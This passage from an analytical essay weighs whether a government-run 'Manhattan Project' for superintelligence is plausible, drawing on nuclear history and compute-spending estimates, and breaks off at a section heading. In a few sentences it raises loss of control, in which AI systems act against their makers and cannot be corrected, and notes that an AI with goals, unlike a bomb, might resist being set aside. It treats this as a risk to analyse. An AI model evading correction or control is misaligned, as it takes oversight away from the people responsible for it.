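# Whether a Manhattan Project for superintelligence is plausible, and how rivals would react

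## The proposal and the questions it raises

A Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be a national effort, started by a government and funded on a wartime scale, to build artificial intelligence far more capable than people. The name comes from the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Since 2024 some Americans have urged their government to start such an effort, and others have predicted that it will do so regardless. Both groups think that the first country to build superintelligence could gain an advantage that the others might never make up. If they are right, every other country has a strong interest in what happens before superintelligence is built.

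### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Neither has an agreed test. In a 2023 survey they cite, 2,778 experts collectively gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few writers think it is already here.

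Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in the equivalent number of chips, usually Nvidia H100s. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and that the largest training run they knew of by mid-2025 took roughly twenty times as many. For at least a decade, more compute and more data have steadily improved AI performance. Compute is also the part of AI that a government could most easily take control of, since chips and power plants are in known places.

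An intelligence explosion is a rapid run of AI progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that each generation helps build the next. These systems can improve chips as well as software. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI engineers. Skeptics answer that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production, which take time. The dispute matters because an explosion could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one.

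Such a large lead would be a strategic monopoly, meaning that one state could impose its terms on all others. Analysts disagree about whether AI could produce one. Some worry that superintelligence could neutralize an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building an impenetrable missile defense. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would protect the deterrent even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. But Rendall and colleagues point out that states might act on their fear of a monopoly even if that fear were mistaken.

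Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions and nobody can correct them. It has no close counterpart in earlier arms races. A state that came second in the race to the atomic bomb had to worry about the state that came first, but in a race to superintelligence, both the winner and the loser might have to worry about the superintelligence itself.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

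In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. Its fourth part, *The Project*, is mostly a forecast. He predicts that the mood in Washington will turn somber "somewhere around 26/27" and that some form of government AGI project will be under way between late 2026 and 2028. He expects an intelligence explosion to follow by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030. As of December 2026, the period he gave for the project has just begun.

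Aschenbrenner expects this to happen much as the American response to the coronavirus did in the spring of 2020. Officials dismissed the virus for weeks while cases grew exponentially, and then within a few more weeks the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of national income. He sees the same pattern in the slow, underfunded start of the atomic bomb program. With AI, he expects scientists, executives and officials to converge gradually on the view that AGI is close, and then a shock to push the government to act. The shock could be a system that helps novices make biological weapons, one that hacks critical infrastructure on its own, or the discovery that Chinese intelligence had penetrated the leading American labs.

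He thinks literal nationalization is possible but doesn't expect it. The government might work with the labs as the Pentagon does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or it might form a joint venture with the labs and the cloud companies. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He concedes that this arrangement would be unusually private by the standards of weapons of mass destruction.

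Aschenbrenner gives several reasons for government involvement, and thinks security alone might be reason enough. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. He doubts any private company could protect that file from a determined Chinese effort to steal it, because that would take intelligence agencies, intrusive vetting of staff and physical defense of data centers. He also objects to a chief executive commanding what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. Finally, he thinks competing companies would race through an intelligence explosion, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety.

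The forecast comes with a foreign policy proposal, in which an inner circle of democracies would pool resources to build superintelligence, much as Britain and the United States agreed to do with the atomic bomb. The coalition would offer all other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses.

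Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive, but he spends much of the essay arguing that the project is *necessary*, which does not mean it will happen. Governments fail to do necessary things fairly often, and he expects this project to be late and clumsy. The pandemic is decent evidence that Congress can spend enormous sums quickly once an emergency is visible. It is weaker evidence that a government would combine rival companies' most valuable assets in one effort, because Congress mostly sent out money in 2020.

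### The commission's recommendation

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) endorsed the idea. Congress created this bipartisan body in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security, and it can only make recommendations. All 12 commissioners voted to approve USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which went to Congress on November 19, 2024 with 32 recommendations. The first of the ten recommendations they ranked as most important was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI.

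The commission attached two concrete measures. One would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, along with the funding for them. Companies deciding whether to build a data center want assurance that the customer will keep paying for several years, which is hard to promise with yearly budgets. The other measure would direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of two priority grades for US defense orders. A supplier that cannot fill all its orders on time must fill DX orders before lower-rated and ordinary commercial ones. For chips or power equipment in short supply, that priority could matter as much as money.

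The commission did not say how much money the program should get or which agency should run it, and it did not ask the labs to merge. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, a Reuters report from the day of publication, that the commissioners stressed public-private partnerships but offered no specific investment strategies. Their definition of AGI is also inconsistent. It begins with systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain but ends with systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is something close to superintelligence. The recommendation therefore leaves unclear which of the two Congress would be funding.

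In the report's technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commissioners argued that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its favor. They judged the two countries neck and neck across emerging technologies as a whole, but put the United States ahead in AI models, total compute and, together with like-minded countries, advanced chips. Their key findings credit China with rapid advances, heavy investment and mixed success in AI, but mention no Chinese crash program for AGI. The commissioners were thus recommending that the United States race for AGI while judging it ahead in AI, and their evidence shows more clearly that China is a capable competitor than that it is also racing for AGI.

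AI policy researchers noticed the proposal at once, according to *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, written that week for the newsletter Hyperdimensional, which also called the commission well respected in Washington. Politicians wanted to outcompete China, but Axios (2025) reported the following February that the Trump administration and Congress also preferred a light touch with the AI industry. That preference is in tension with a program to direct the industry.

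The commission did not publicly repeat the recommendation a year later. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) has 28 items. One, on advanced technology competition with China, is classified, and the AGI program is not among the others. In November 2026 the commissioners made 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, covers two AI measures among them, security reviews for sensitive uses of Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and new conditions on exports of advanced chips to China. Both measures restrict a competitor, and neither requires a national project.

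### What counts as a national project

People use the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" for many different things, and the US Department of Energy has applied the comparison to AI generally. Berg and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, define it more narrowly as a project that the government initiates, that consolidates private AI resources such as compute, and whose total investment in compute reaches a share of national income similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program at its peak. They put those peaks at 0.4% and 0.8% of US GDP, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year at the size of the economy in 2025. They don't recommend or predict such a project, and they leave open how secret it would be and how much it would rely on private companies. Their definition is about the United States, but it could apply to any country because the spending threshold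 is a share of national income.

A national project is an effort to build AGI or superintelligence that has all three features. The commission's proposal has the first. It may not have the second, because a government can sign contracts with five competing companies and leave them competing. Nobody can judge the third without a budget. Aschenbrenner's version qualifies if the labs actually merge, but it probably doesn't if the arrangement is more like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing.

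Spending is the least informative of the three. Berg and Ho extrapolated Nvidia's sales and found that American purchases of AI hardware were already on course to average around $230 billion a year without a national project. A country could therefore reach Apollo's share of income while its companies kept competing for customers, so pooling would distinguish a national project from an ordinary boom.

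The test also applies to a rival proposal. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept that the United States needs a very large AGI program but want it modeled on Apollo: public, civilian, and aimed at spreading AI through schools, hospitals and small businesses. (Chessen is a former American diplomat, and Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer.) They regard AGI as a general-purpose technology and call the belief that it would be a "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided. Their program would be a government initiative, possibly on the right scale, but it would distribute resources rather than concentrate them as a national project does. The disagreement depends on whether AGI could give one country a strategic monopoly. If it couldn't, the country that uses AI best would gain the most, and there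 would be much less reason to concentrate everything on building AGI first.

### Three questions

Whether a country could carry out a national project is a separate question from whether it would. A country might have the money, chips, electricity and researchers and still leave the work to its companies, because they are doing well enough or have the political strength to resist a national project. Or a government might badly want a project but depend on chips from a factory abroad that it cannot protect.

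The next question is whether the leading state, the one nearer to superintelligence, would stop a project already under way if a rival demanded it. It would have an obvious reason to refuse, since stopping means giving up the prize and perhaps letting the rival take it. But if Rendall and colleagues are right that a race could end in loss of control, with no human government in charge, stopping might be in the leading state's own interest, provided that everyone else stops too. A lot then depends on whether the two sides could check on each other, and on what the rival could do if the leading state refused.

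The last question is what a weaker state would do to avoid dependence, where its security or economy relies on AI that another state can withhold or use against it. It might build its own systems, steal the leader's, join the leader's coalition or try to sabotage the project. Aschenbrenner expects some of this, since his project needs protection against theft, sabotage and outright attack. He also expects an offer of shared benefits to persuade many states not to compete, but the offer works only if they believe the leader will keep its promises once it no longer has to.

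These questions apply whether the United States or China is ahead. The American literature usually assumes that the United States is, and the commission's 2024 ranking supports that for AI models. Chessen and Martell are less sure that the United States would stay ahead in a race. Training AI takes huge numbers of power plants and data centers, and by their figures China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. China also has a history of national technology projects, including the one that produced its own atomic bomb in 1964. Swapping the countries is a useful check on one's reasoning, since anyone confident that Washington would ignore a Chinese demand to stop needs some reason to think that Beijing would heed an American one. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race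 to superintelligence, but they, like Chessen and Martell, worry that an American project could change that.

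## What the Manhattan Project was, and how far the comparison holds

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 until the end of 1946, when a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over. People who invoke the project today usually have its size, speed and success in mind. They less often mention that it began with a mistaken belief about the enemy and continued after its leaders learned that the belief was wrong.

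### How it began

Scientists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in the winter of 1938. The next year Albert Einstein signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to look into its military uses, and the government set up a small committee. Little happened for two years. The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates in *The Manhattan Project* that the United States spent about $15 million on fission research from 1939 through 1941. In 1944 the Army spent that much on the bomb every six days.

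Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, at first doubted that a bomb was worth the money and the scientists. But two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had calculated that a bomb would need much less enriched uranium than people thought, and in 1941 a British committee sent the result to Washington. Their figure was too low (the Germans made a better estimate), but it persuaded Bush and Conant. Bush took his proposals straight to Roosevelt, who approved a $400 million program, apparently without consulting anyone else.

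Wellerstein considers the bomb an improbable outcome of the war. He thinks that if more officials had had a say, they could easily have delayed or prevented the program. The Manhattan Project is therefore an awkward precedent for the broad consensus that Aschenbrenner expects. Bush had to convince only Roosevelt in 1942, while anyone proposing to merge the AI labs would have to convince Congress, the White House and several very rich companies.

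The United States started the Manhattan Project out of a sincere fear of a German bomb. But the German army had decided against a major effort in early 1942, some months before the American crash program began. Its experts thought a bomb was feasible but too expensive, risky and slow for a war they expected to win soon, so Germany kept only a small reactor program. Opponents of a Manhattan Project for AI, for example in a Common Dreams article, point out that the German threat had largely subsided by the time the original project got going. A government can evidently start a race because it wrongly believes it has a competitor, which is a reason to examine claims about what China is building carefully.

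### Command, cost and workforce

General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers took command in September 1942. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, a CSIS paper by Army general Jake Kwon and analyst Benjamin Jensen, describes how Groves's organization acquired land, signed industrial contracts, arranged power and water, and in under two years built whole towns at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Hanford in Washington State and Los Alamos in New Mexico. Groves also secured the right to use the highest wartime priority rating, AAA, which put his orders ahead of nearly everyone else's. The DX rating that the U.S.-China commission requested for AI works in a similar way. By one estimate, the project was using more than half of the Army's construction labor and steel in 1943. Oak Ridge alone used about 1% of the country's electricity.

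Almost all of this effort went into making the explosive material. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and it is chemically identical to the rest, so it could be separated only by a tiny difference in mass. Nobody knew which method would work on an industrial scale. An ordinary program would have tested the methods first and then built the best one, but Groves paid to build plants for several at once to save time. His engineers eventually ran three of them in sequence. A thermal plant raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.86%, a gaseous diffusion plant took it to 23%, and an electromagnetic plant finished at an average of 84%. Reactors at Hanford meanwhile produced plutonium, the other possible fuel.

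The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion during the war, five times Vannevar Bush's estimate but less than the roughly $3 billion the country spent on the B-29 bomber. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the gaseous diffusion plant at $512 million and the electromagnetic plant at $478 million, each more than Bush's estimate for the entire program. Oak Ridge accounted for 63% of all spending. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, accounted for 4%, according to Wellerstein's *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013).

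Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Because people kept leaving, the total number who worked on it was far higher, perhaps half a million by August 1945. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20% a month. Some fell ill, found other jobs or disliked the living conditions, and managers fired many for not turning up. Judged by its payroll, the project was mainly a hurried construction program, and Los Alamos never had more than a couple of thousand employees.

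The Manhattan Project also nearly finished too late to be used in the war. It had produced only three bombs by the summer of 1945, and if it had taken a few months longer, it could have produced none before Japan surrendered or the United States invaded. People who call for a new Manhattan Project are therefore citing a gamble that happened to succeed. Given what both governments knew in 1942, Germany's decision not to gamble looks at least as reasonable as the American decision to do so.

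### Secrecy

Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the work, so the early money came from the president's discretionary funds. Members of Congress who asked about the project, including Senator Harry Truman, got no answers. The administration eventually told a few of them about it so that they could approve further spending and keep their colleagues quiet. Wellerstein thinks secrecy also hid the cost overruns and a change of purpose. The scientists had begun work on a deterrent against Germany, and by the end fewer than a dozen people were deciding how to use a weapon against Japan.

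The Manhattan Project's security did not keep out Soviet spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, and Theodore Hall, a young American, each passed information about the bomb's design from Los Alamos to Soviet intelligence. Germany and Japan did stay ignorant, but Wellerstein attributes that largely to their weak intelligence networks in the United States, since they missed several prominent leaks. Groves had an Army counterintelligence chief, armed guards, wartime censorship and isolated sites. An AI project with fewer of these advantages seems unlikely to keep its secrets any better.

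Secrecy also explains why no government publicly demanded that the Americans stop. Germany and Japan didn't know about the project, and a demand from either would have meant little when both were already fighting the United States. Stalin knew, but he was an ally who needed American help, and he could hardly protest about a program he had learned of from spies. The Manhattan Project is the obvious precedent for building a decisive weapon first, but it provides almost no direct evidence of how a leading state responds to a rival's demand to stop in peacetime. The closest evidence it provides is about whether the people working on it wanted to stop.

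### Rotblat and the end of the German threat

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. He had worked on the bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In March 1944, he recalled four decades later in *Rotblat Account*, Groves remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

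Many people say that Joseph Rotblat was the only one to leave the project on moral grounds. OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a history page from the US Energy Department, and Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb*, a review of a Rotblat biography, say this only of scientists at wartime Los Alamos, who were a small fraction of the project's workforce. Marnham adds that a few leading physicists, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, had refused to take part.

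Security officers made Rotblat promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving, and he and his superior, James Chadwick, agreed on a cover story about his wife, who was still in Poland. If other scientists left for the same reason, they might have had cover stories too. The Nuclear Museum is more guarded about Rotblat's motive, saying he left "ostensibly on grounds of conscience". Rotblat himself gave several reasons, including Groves's remark and the likelihood that the war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready. The familiar version is probably right about Los Alamos, but that doesn't justify extending it to the whole project.

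Rotblat most often heard that the other scientists stayed out of curiosity about whether the calculations would come true. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought the majority were content to let other people decide how to use their work. A group of scientists at the University of Chicago did try to open a discussion about the shift from Germany to Japan. About 70 signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard in July 1945, but even they asked for limits on using the bomb, not an end to the project.

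The project's spending shows little sign of hesitation. Robert Norris, a biographer of Groves, posted the official monthly figures as "Stan" in a comment on Wellerstein's article about the workforce. By the end of 1944 the project had spent about $1.3 billion of the $1.9 billion it would spend through 1945. Monthly spending had begun to fall by then, as expected once the plants were built, but the highest month of 1945 was May, when Germany surrendered.

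A project of this size can outlive the rival that justified it. By the time the German threat had gone, the plants were running, a bomb was perhaps months away, and the United States was still at war with Japan. Because of that war, the case is less general than it looks, but it still gives reason to doubt that an American AI project would stop if China dropped out.

### Compton and the atmosphere

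In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might set off fusion in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's work at Chicago, is said to have decided that the work would stop if the chance of this was greater than about three in a million. Writers on AI risk sometimes cite this as a model for handling catastrophic risks.

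The three-in-a-million figure is poorly sourced. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Compton. Compton gave no number in his 1956 memoir. He wrote that he and Robert Oppenheimer agreed in 1942 to go ahead only if the calculations showed reliably that a bomb could not explode the air or the sea, which is a stricter standard than a small probability. Hans Bethe, who did the early calculations, denied in 1976 that there had ever been a three-in-a-million estimate. He said the physics made ignition impossible, not just unlikely. A 1946 Los Alamos report explains that the heated air would lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could replace it.

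Project leaders seem to have taken the danger seriously and made continuing depend on a calculation, though the famous threshold is doubtful. They settled the matter among themselves long before the July 1945 test, with no outside body to check the answer. They could answer their question with known physics, whereas nobody can write down a comparable equation for whether a superintelligent system will obey its makers.

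### Where AI differs

The uncertainties in the two cases are nearly reversed. In 1942 physicists had a good idea what a bomb would do but didn't know whether they could make enough material for one. Kwon and Jensen argue that AI developers already rely on known mathematics and types of model, and compete over data, chips and refinements. Developers understand fairly well how to make systems more capable, but much less about what the finished system will do. A bomb also has no goals, so it would not resist being put back in storage if scientists had misjudged its yield.

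The bomb was a defined device, so everyone at Los Alamos could agree on what finishing meant, and they successfully tested one on July 16, 1945. AGI has no agreed test, so a national project could run for years after rivals considered it dangerous, or declare success well before then. This ambiguity would also complicate a demand to stop, because the two sides would first have to agree on what the leading state must stop doing.

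The two projects also differ in how much harm the first working version could do, as the historian Adam Tooze points out in an October 2026 Financial Times article. The first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilization, and that larger danger arrived only with the hydrogen bombs of the 1950s. The world had some years to get used to nuclear weapons before they could threaten everyone. If an intelligence explosion is possible, a single superintelligence program might go from the smaller danger to the larger one.

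A shortage of chips is also less limiting than a shortage of bomb material was. A bomb builder short of enriched uranium or plutonium couldn't make up for it with more ordinary uranium. Chessen and Martell note that China can partly offset American export controls by using older chips in large numbers and getting more out of each one. Chips also have many harmless uses, so a large stock of them is weaker evidence of a country's intentions than a stock of bomb-grade uranium would be.

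Private contractors built and ran most of the Manhattan Project's plants, but the government owned the product and chose what to do with it. Today the heads of a few companies decide when to release powerful AI models. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares them to the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. She thinks the nuclear analogy is useful here because it draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to single individuals. Unlike a missile launch, though, releasing a model may cause harm indirectly, by enabling somebody else to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

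Gibbons quotes two experts who argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of a capability that anyone can use and improve. This is a good objection to calling today's AI industry a Manhattan Project, but it is weaker against the proposal to create one, because the government could keep its best models secret and treat them as weapons. However, such a project would begin with companies, researchers and customers spread around the world, and with much of the basic knowledge already published. Groves could seal off his project early partly because hardly anyone had built anything yet.

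Gibbons wants to buy time for the US government to address AI's dangers. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, draw a different lesson from nuclear history. They conclude that governing AI at home is more urgent and harder than setting up international frameworks.

### Stopping and the stock market

Tooze sees the main difference in political economy. The Manhattan Project was state-led industrial policy, and it opened an era of government-funded research that, he says, the Trump administration and Elon Musk oppose. AI came out of companies that sold search and advertising. They first paid for it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street and risky debt as costs rose. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of existential danger, many people suspect them of seeking regulation that would protect their position, a motive nobody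 could have attributed to Rotblat.

This affects whether a country would stop. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, repeats an observation by his colleague Esteban Actis that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a stock market crash. Actis concludes that the United States has no incentive to slow down on AI, since its economy would collapse. That goes too far, because the pandemic shutdowns that Aschenbrenner takes as his model show that governments will accept enormous economic damage when they fear something worse. But Actis is right that stopping would be much more expensive now than in 1944, and that many shareholders would lobby against it.

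Tooze also complains that the analogy is consoling, because people who invoke it already know that the Manhattan Project worked and that the world survived. He has a point, but his own contrast between the bomb and AI is a little too neat. He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, and says that contractors who received much of it worked to keep Washington alarmed. If so, commercial interests contributed to the nuclear arms race too, although they arrived after the first bomb, whereas in AI they came first.

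### What carries over, and the Apollo alternative

Supporters of the comparison can concede most of this. Kwon and Jensen accept that AI needs a broad network of firms more than secluded scientists, but they reply that someone still has to build large sites quickly, power them and guard them from spies, and the Army has done that before. *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (The National Interest, 2025) argues that the real lessons of the original are talent and steady research funding, and that China is the country applying them. The Department of Energy's official history (2010) likewise credits the project with providing the organizational model for later American "big science".

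Urgency and fear of a rival also carry over, and may matter most. Wellerstein dislikes casual calls for new Manhattan Projects and would want another only if there were an existential threat on the scale of the feared Nazi bomb. Aschenbrenner and the commissioners believe they face a similar threat. We can't tell from the historical parallel whether they are right, but it does suggest how they might act if they were mistaken.

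Chessen and Martell prefer the Apollo program as a model partly because they worry about public trust. American nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in 70 years, by their count, yet people still associate it with the bomb. They fear that a secret military AGI program would damage AI's reputation in the same way. Apollo was open, and it paid for education (Martell's mother earned a mathematics degree in 1962 on an Apollo-related scholarship). Their Apollo-style AI program would fund safety research, new power plants and less popular approaches to AI in case the current one disappoints. It would also include careful diplomacy with China.

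Their case for openness is stronger than their case for Apollo. They criticize the Manhattan Project for having a single purpose, but Apollo also had a narrow purpose, to put people on the moon and bring them back. It was also a race against a rival, and Wellerstein notes that many Americans at the time saw it as extravagant propaganda. The Soviet Union could tolerate losing that race because a moon landing gave the United States no power to disarm it. If Beijing believed that AGI would give Washington such power, a civilian agency and a scholarship program would probably not reassure it.

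## Whether one project could gather the money, chips, power and people, and stay secret

Groves had to build an industry before he could make a bomb, whereas an American AI project would start with one that already exists and is growing very quickly. The question is how much a government could add to it. Berg and Ho made the most explicit estimate in July 2025, and we can now check parts of it against what has happened since.

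### Epoch's calculation

Berg and Ho imagine a project that spends $244 billion a year, Apollo's peak share of national income, for three years. At the end of 2027 it puts every chip it has bought to work on one training run lasting 100 days. Their sum is:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

Hardware takes 80% of the budget, and Berg and Ho expect a dollar to buy 30% more computing each year, so three years of hardware spending buys as much computing as about $779 billion would at first-year prices. Each of those dollars buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, which corresponds to an H100 costing about $45,000. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so Berg and Ho assume they reach only 40% of their top speed. The final factor of 2 comes from switching from 16-bit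 to 8-bit numbers, which the chips handle twice as fast.

| Assumption | Value used | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $244 billion | The Manhattan Project's share ($122 billion) halves the result, to 6 × 10²⁸ |
| Years of spending | 3 | A single year at first-year prices gives 3 × 10²⁸ |
| Yearly gain in computing per dollar | 30% | No gain cuts the result by a quarter |
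| Length of the run | 100 days | 200 days doubles the result |
| Share of top speed achieved | 40% | 30% cuts the result by a quarter |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit halves the result |

Lengthening the run looks like the easiest way to increase its total compute. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, but thinks the trend could end around 2027. A long run ties up chips while better chips and methods arrive. None of these changes would make the run small, though. Even if Berg and Ho's estimate were ten times too high, the run would still be over 20 times as large as the largest known run, Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

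They also made an estimate from chip supply. Extrapolating Nvidia's sales to American customers, they projected 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, about 10,000 times GPT-4's training, lies between their two results. The supply-based result seems generous. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis. At 40% of that speed, 27 million of them would perform 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.

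### Private money got there first

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is about as much as Berg and Ho's hypothetical project had to spend over three years ($732 billion). It is also about 2.4% of GDP, using Berg and Ho's GDP figure, or six times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

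That comparison somewhat overstates the companies' domestic AI spending, since they also build abroad and buy things other than AI hardware. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) counts only AI-related construction, hardware and networking inside the United States. This spending was about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, the same as Apollo's peak, and has kept rising since. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) uses a broader category of computers, telecoms equipment and data center shells, which came to 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024.

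So the United States has reached the wartime share without a national project. An Apollo-sized budget would add about a third to what the four companies spend, but it might not buy much right away. Microsoft recently cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, and rental prices for AI chips rose roughly 30% in early 2026. If a government entered this market with $244 billion, part of the money would go to bidding up the price of chips that American companies were going to buy anyway.

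Public money could matter more in a few years. Epoch AI expected the investments of the largest cloud companies to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which would make them rely more on borrowing. Worldwide AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The same analysis finds that once the leading labs use most of the world's compute, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if investment more than doubled every year. A government that believed it was in a race might be willing to fund that growth, while private investors might well hesitate.

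The chips have also arrived early. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and Epoch AI expected the stock to roughly triple in 2026 as it had in 2025. Some 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, report Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That implies about 14 million in the country at the start of 2026 and perhaps 43 million at the end. If so, the United States passed Berg and Ho's 27 million about a year ahead of their schedule. (Part of the difference is definitional, since they counted only Nvidia's chips and the newer figures include Google's and Amazon's. Chips also take weeks or months to install.)

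Berg and Ho's price assumptions also still look accurate. Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI, holds about 1.11 million H100-equivalents and cost $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). That is around $32,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings, and Berg and Ho's assumptions imply almost the same price for 2027.

### What pooling would add

If the money and chips already exist, a national project would mainly put them under one management. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year.

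Newer data gives a slightly lower figure. By the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's superintelligence lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Together they used 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. The estimates are rough (DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million), but the ratio is unlikely to be as low as 2 or as high as 10. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace, merging with the other four would give OpenAI about as much compute as waiting eleven months.

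A government could go further and take chips from everyone else. The five labs together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, place advertisements or serve cloud customers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so few owners would be involved. All the AI chips in the United States at that time amounted to about eight times OpenAI's supply. But those chips were earning money, and about half of OpenAI's compute was serving its roughly one billion users. If a project switched those services off, it would gain a lot of compute but lose the revenue that was paying for more.

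Pooling also becomes less valuable as the leaders pull ahead. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing a third faster than the industry, their combined share of world compute would rise from about 20% to 80% within five years. A company that already had half of all compute could at most double it by absorbing everyone else's. A national project would therefore gain more from pooling if it started soon.

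Combining the labs' ideas might be worth more than combining their chips. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI interviewed over 100 specialists about how a national project might work. Lab researchers told them that a single new training method can make training ten times more efficient. If each lab has one or two such methods that the others lack, a merger would help them all. Nobody outside the labs knows how much the labs could still learn from each other, and some of their secrets have surely leaked already.

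It's also unclear what a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would achieve. Colossus 2 alone could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁷ in 100 days, 15 times as many as Grok 4's training took, yet there is no public sign that anyone has tried a run that large. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations. Labs use much of their compute for experiments and for serving customers. Berg and Ho's estimate is a good measure of the resources a project could gather, but it doesn't show how soon those resources would produce a superintelligence.

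### Power and packaging

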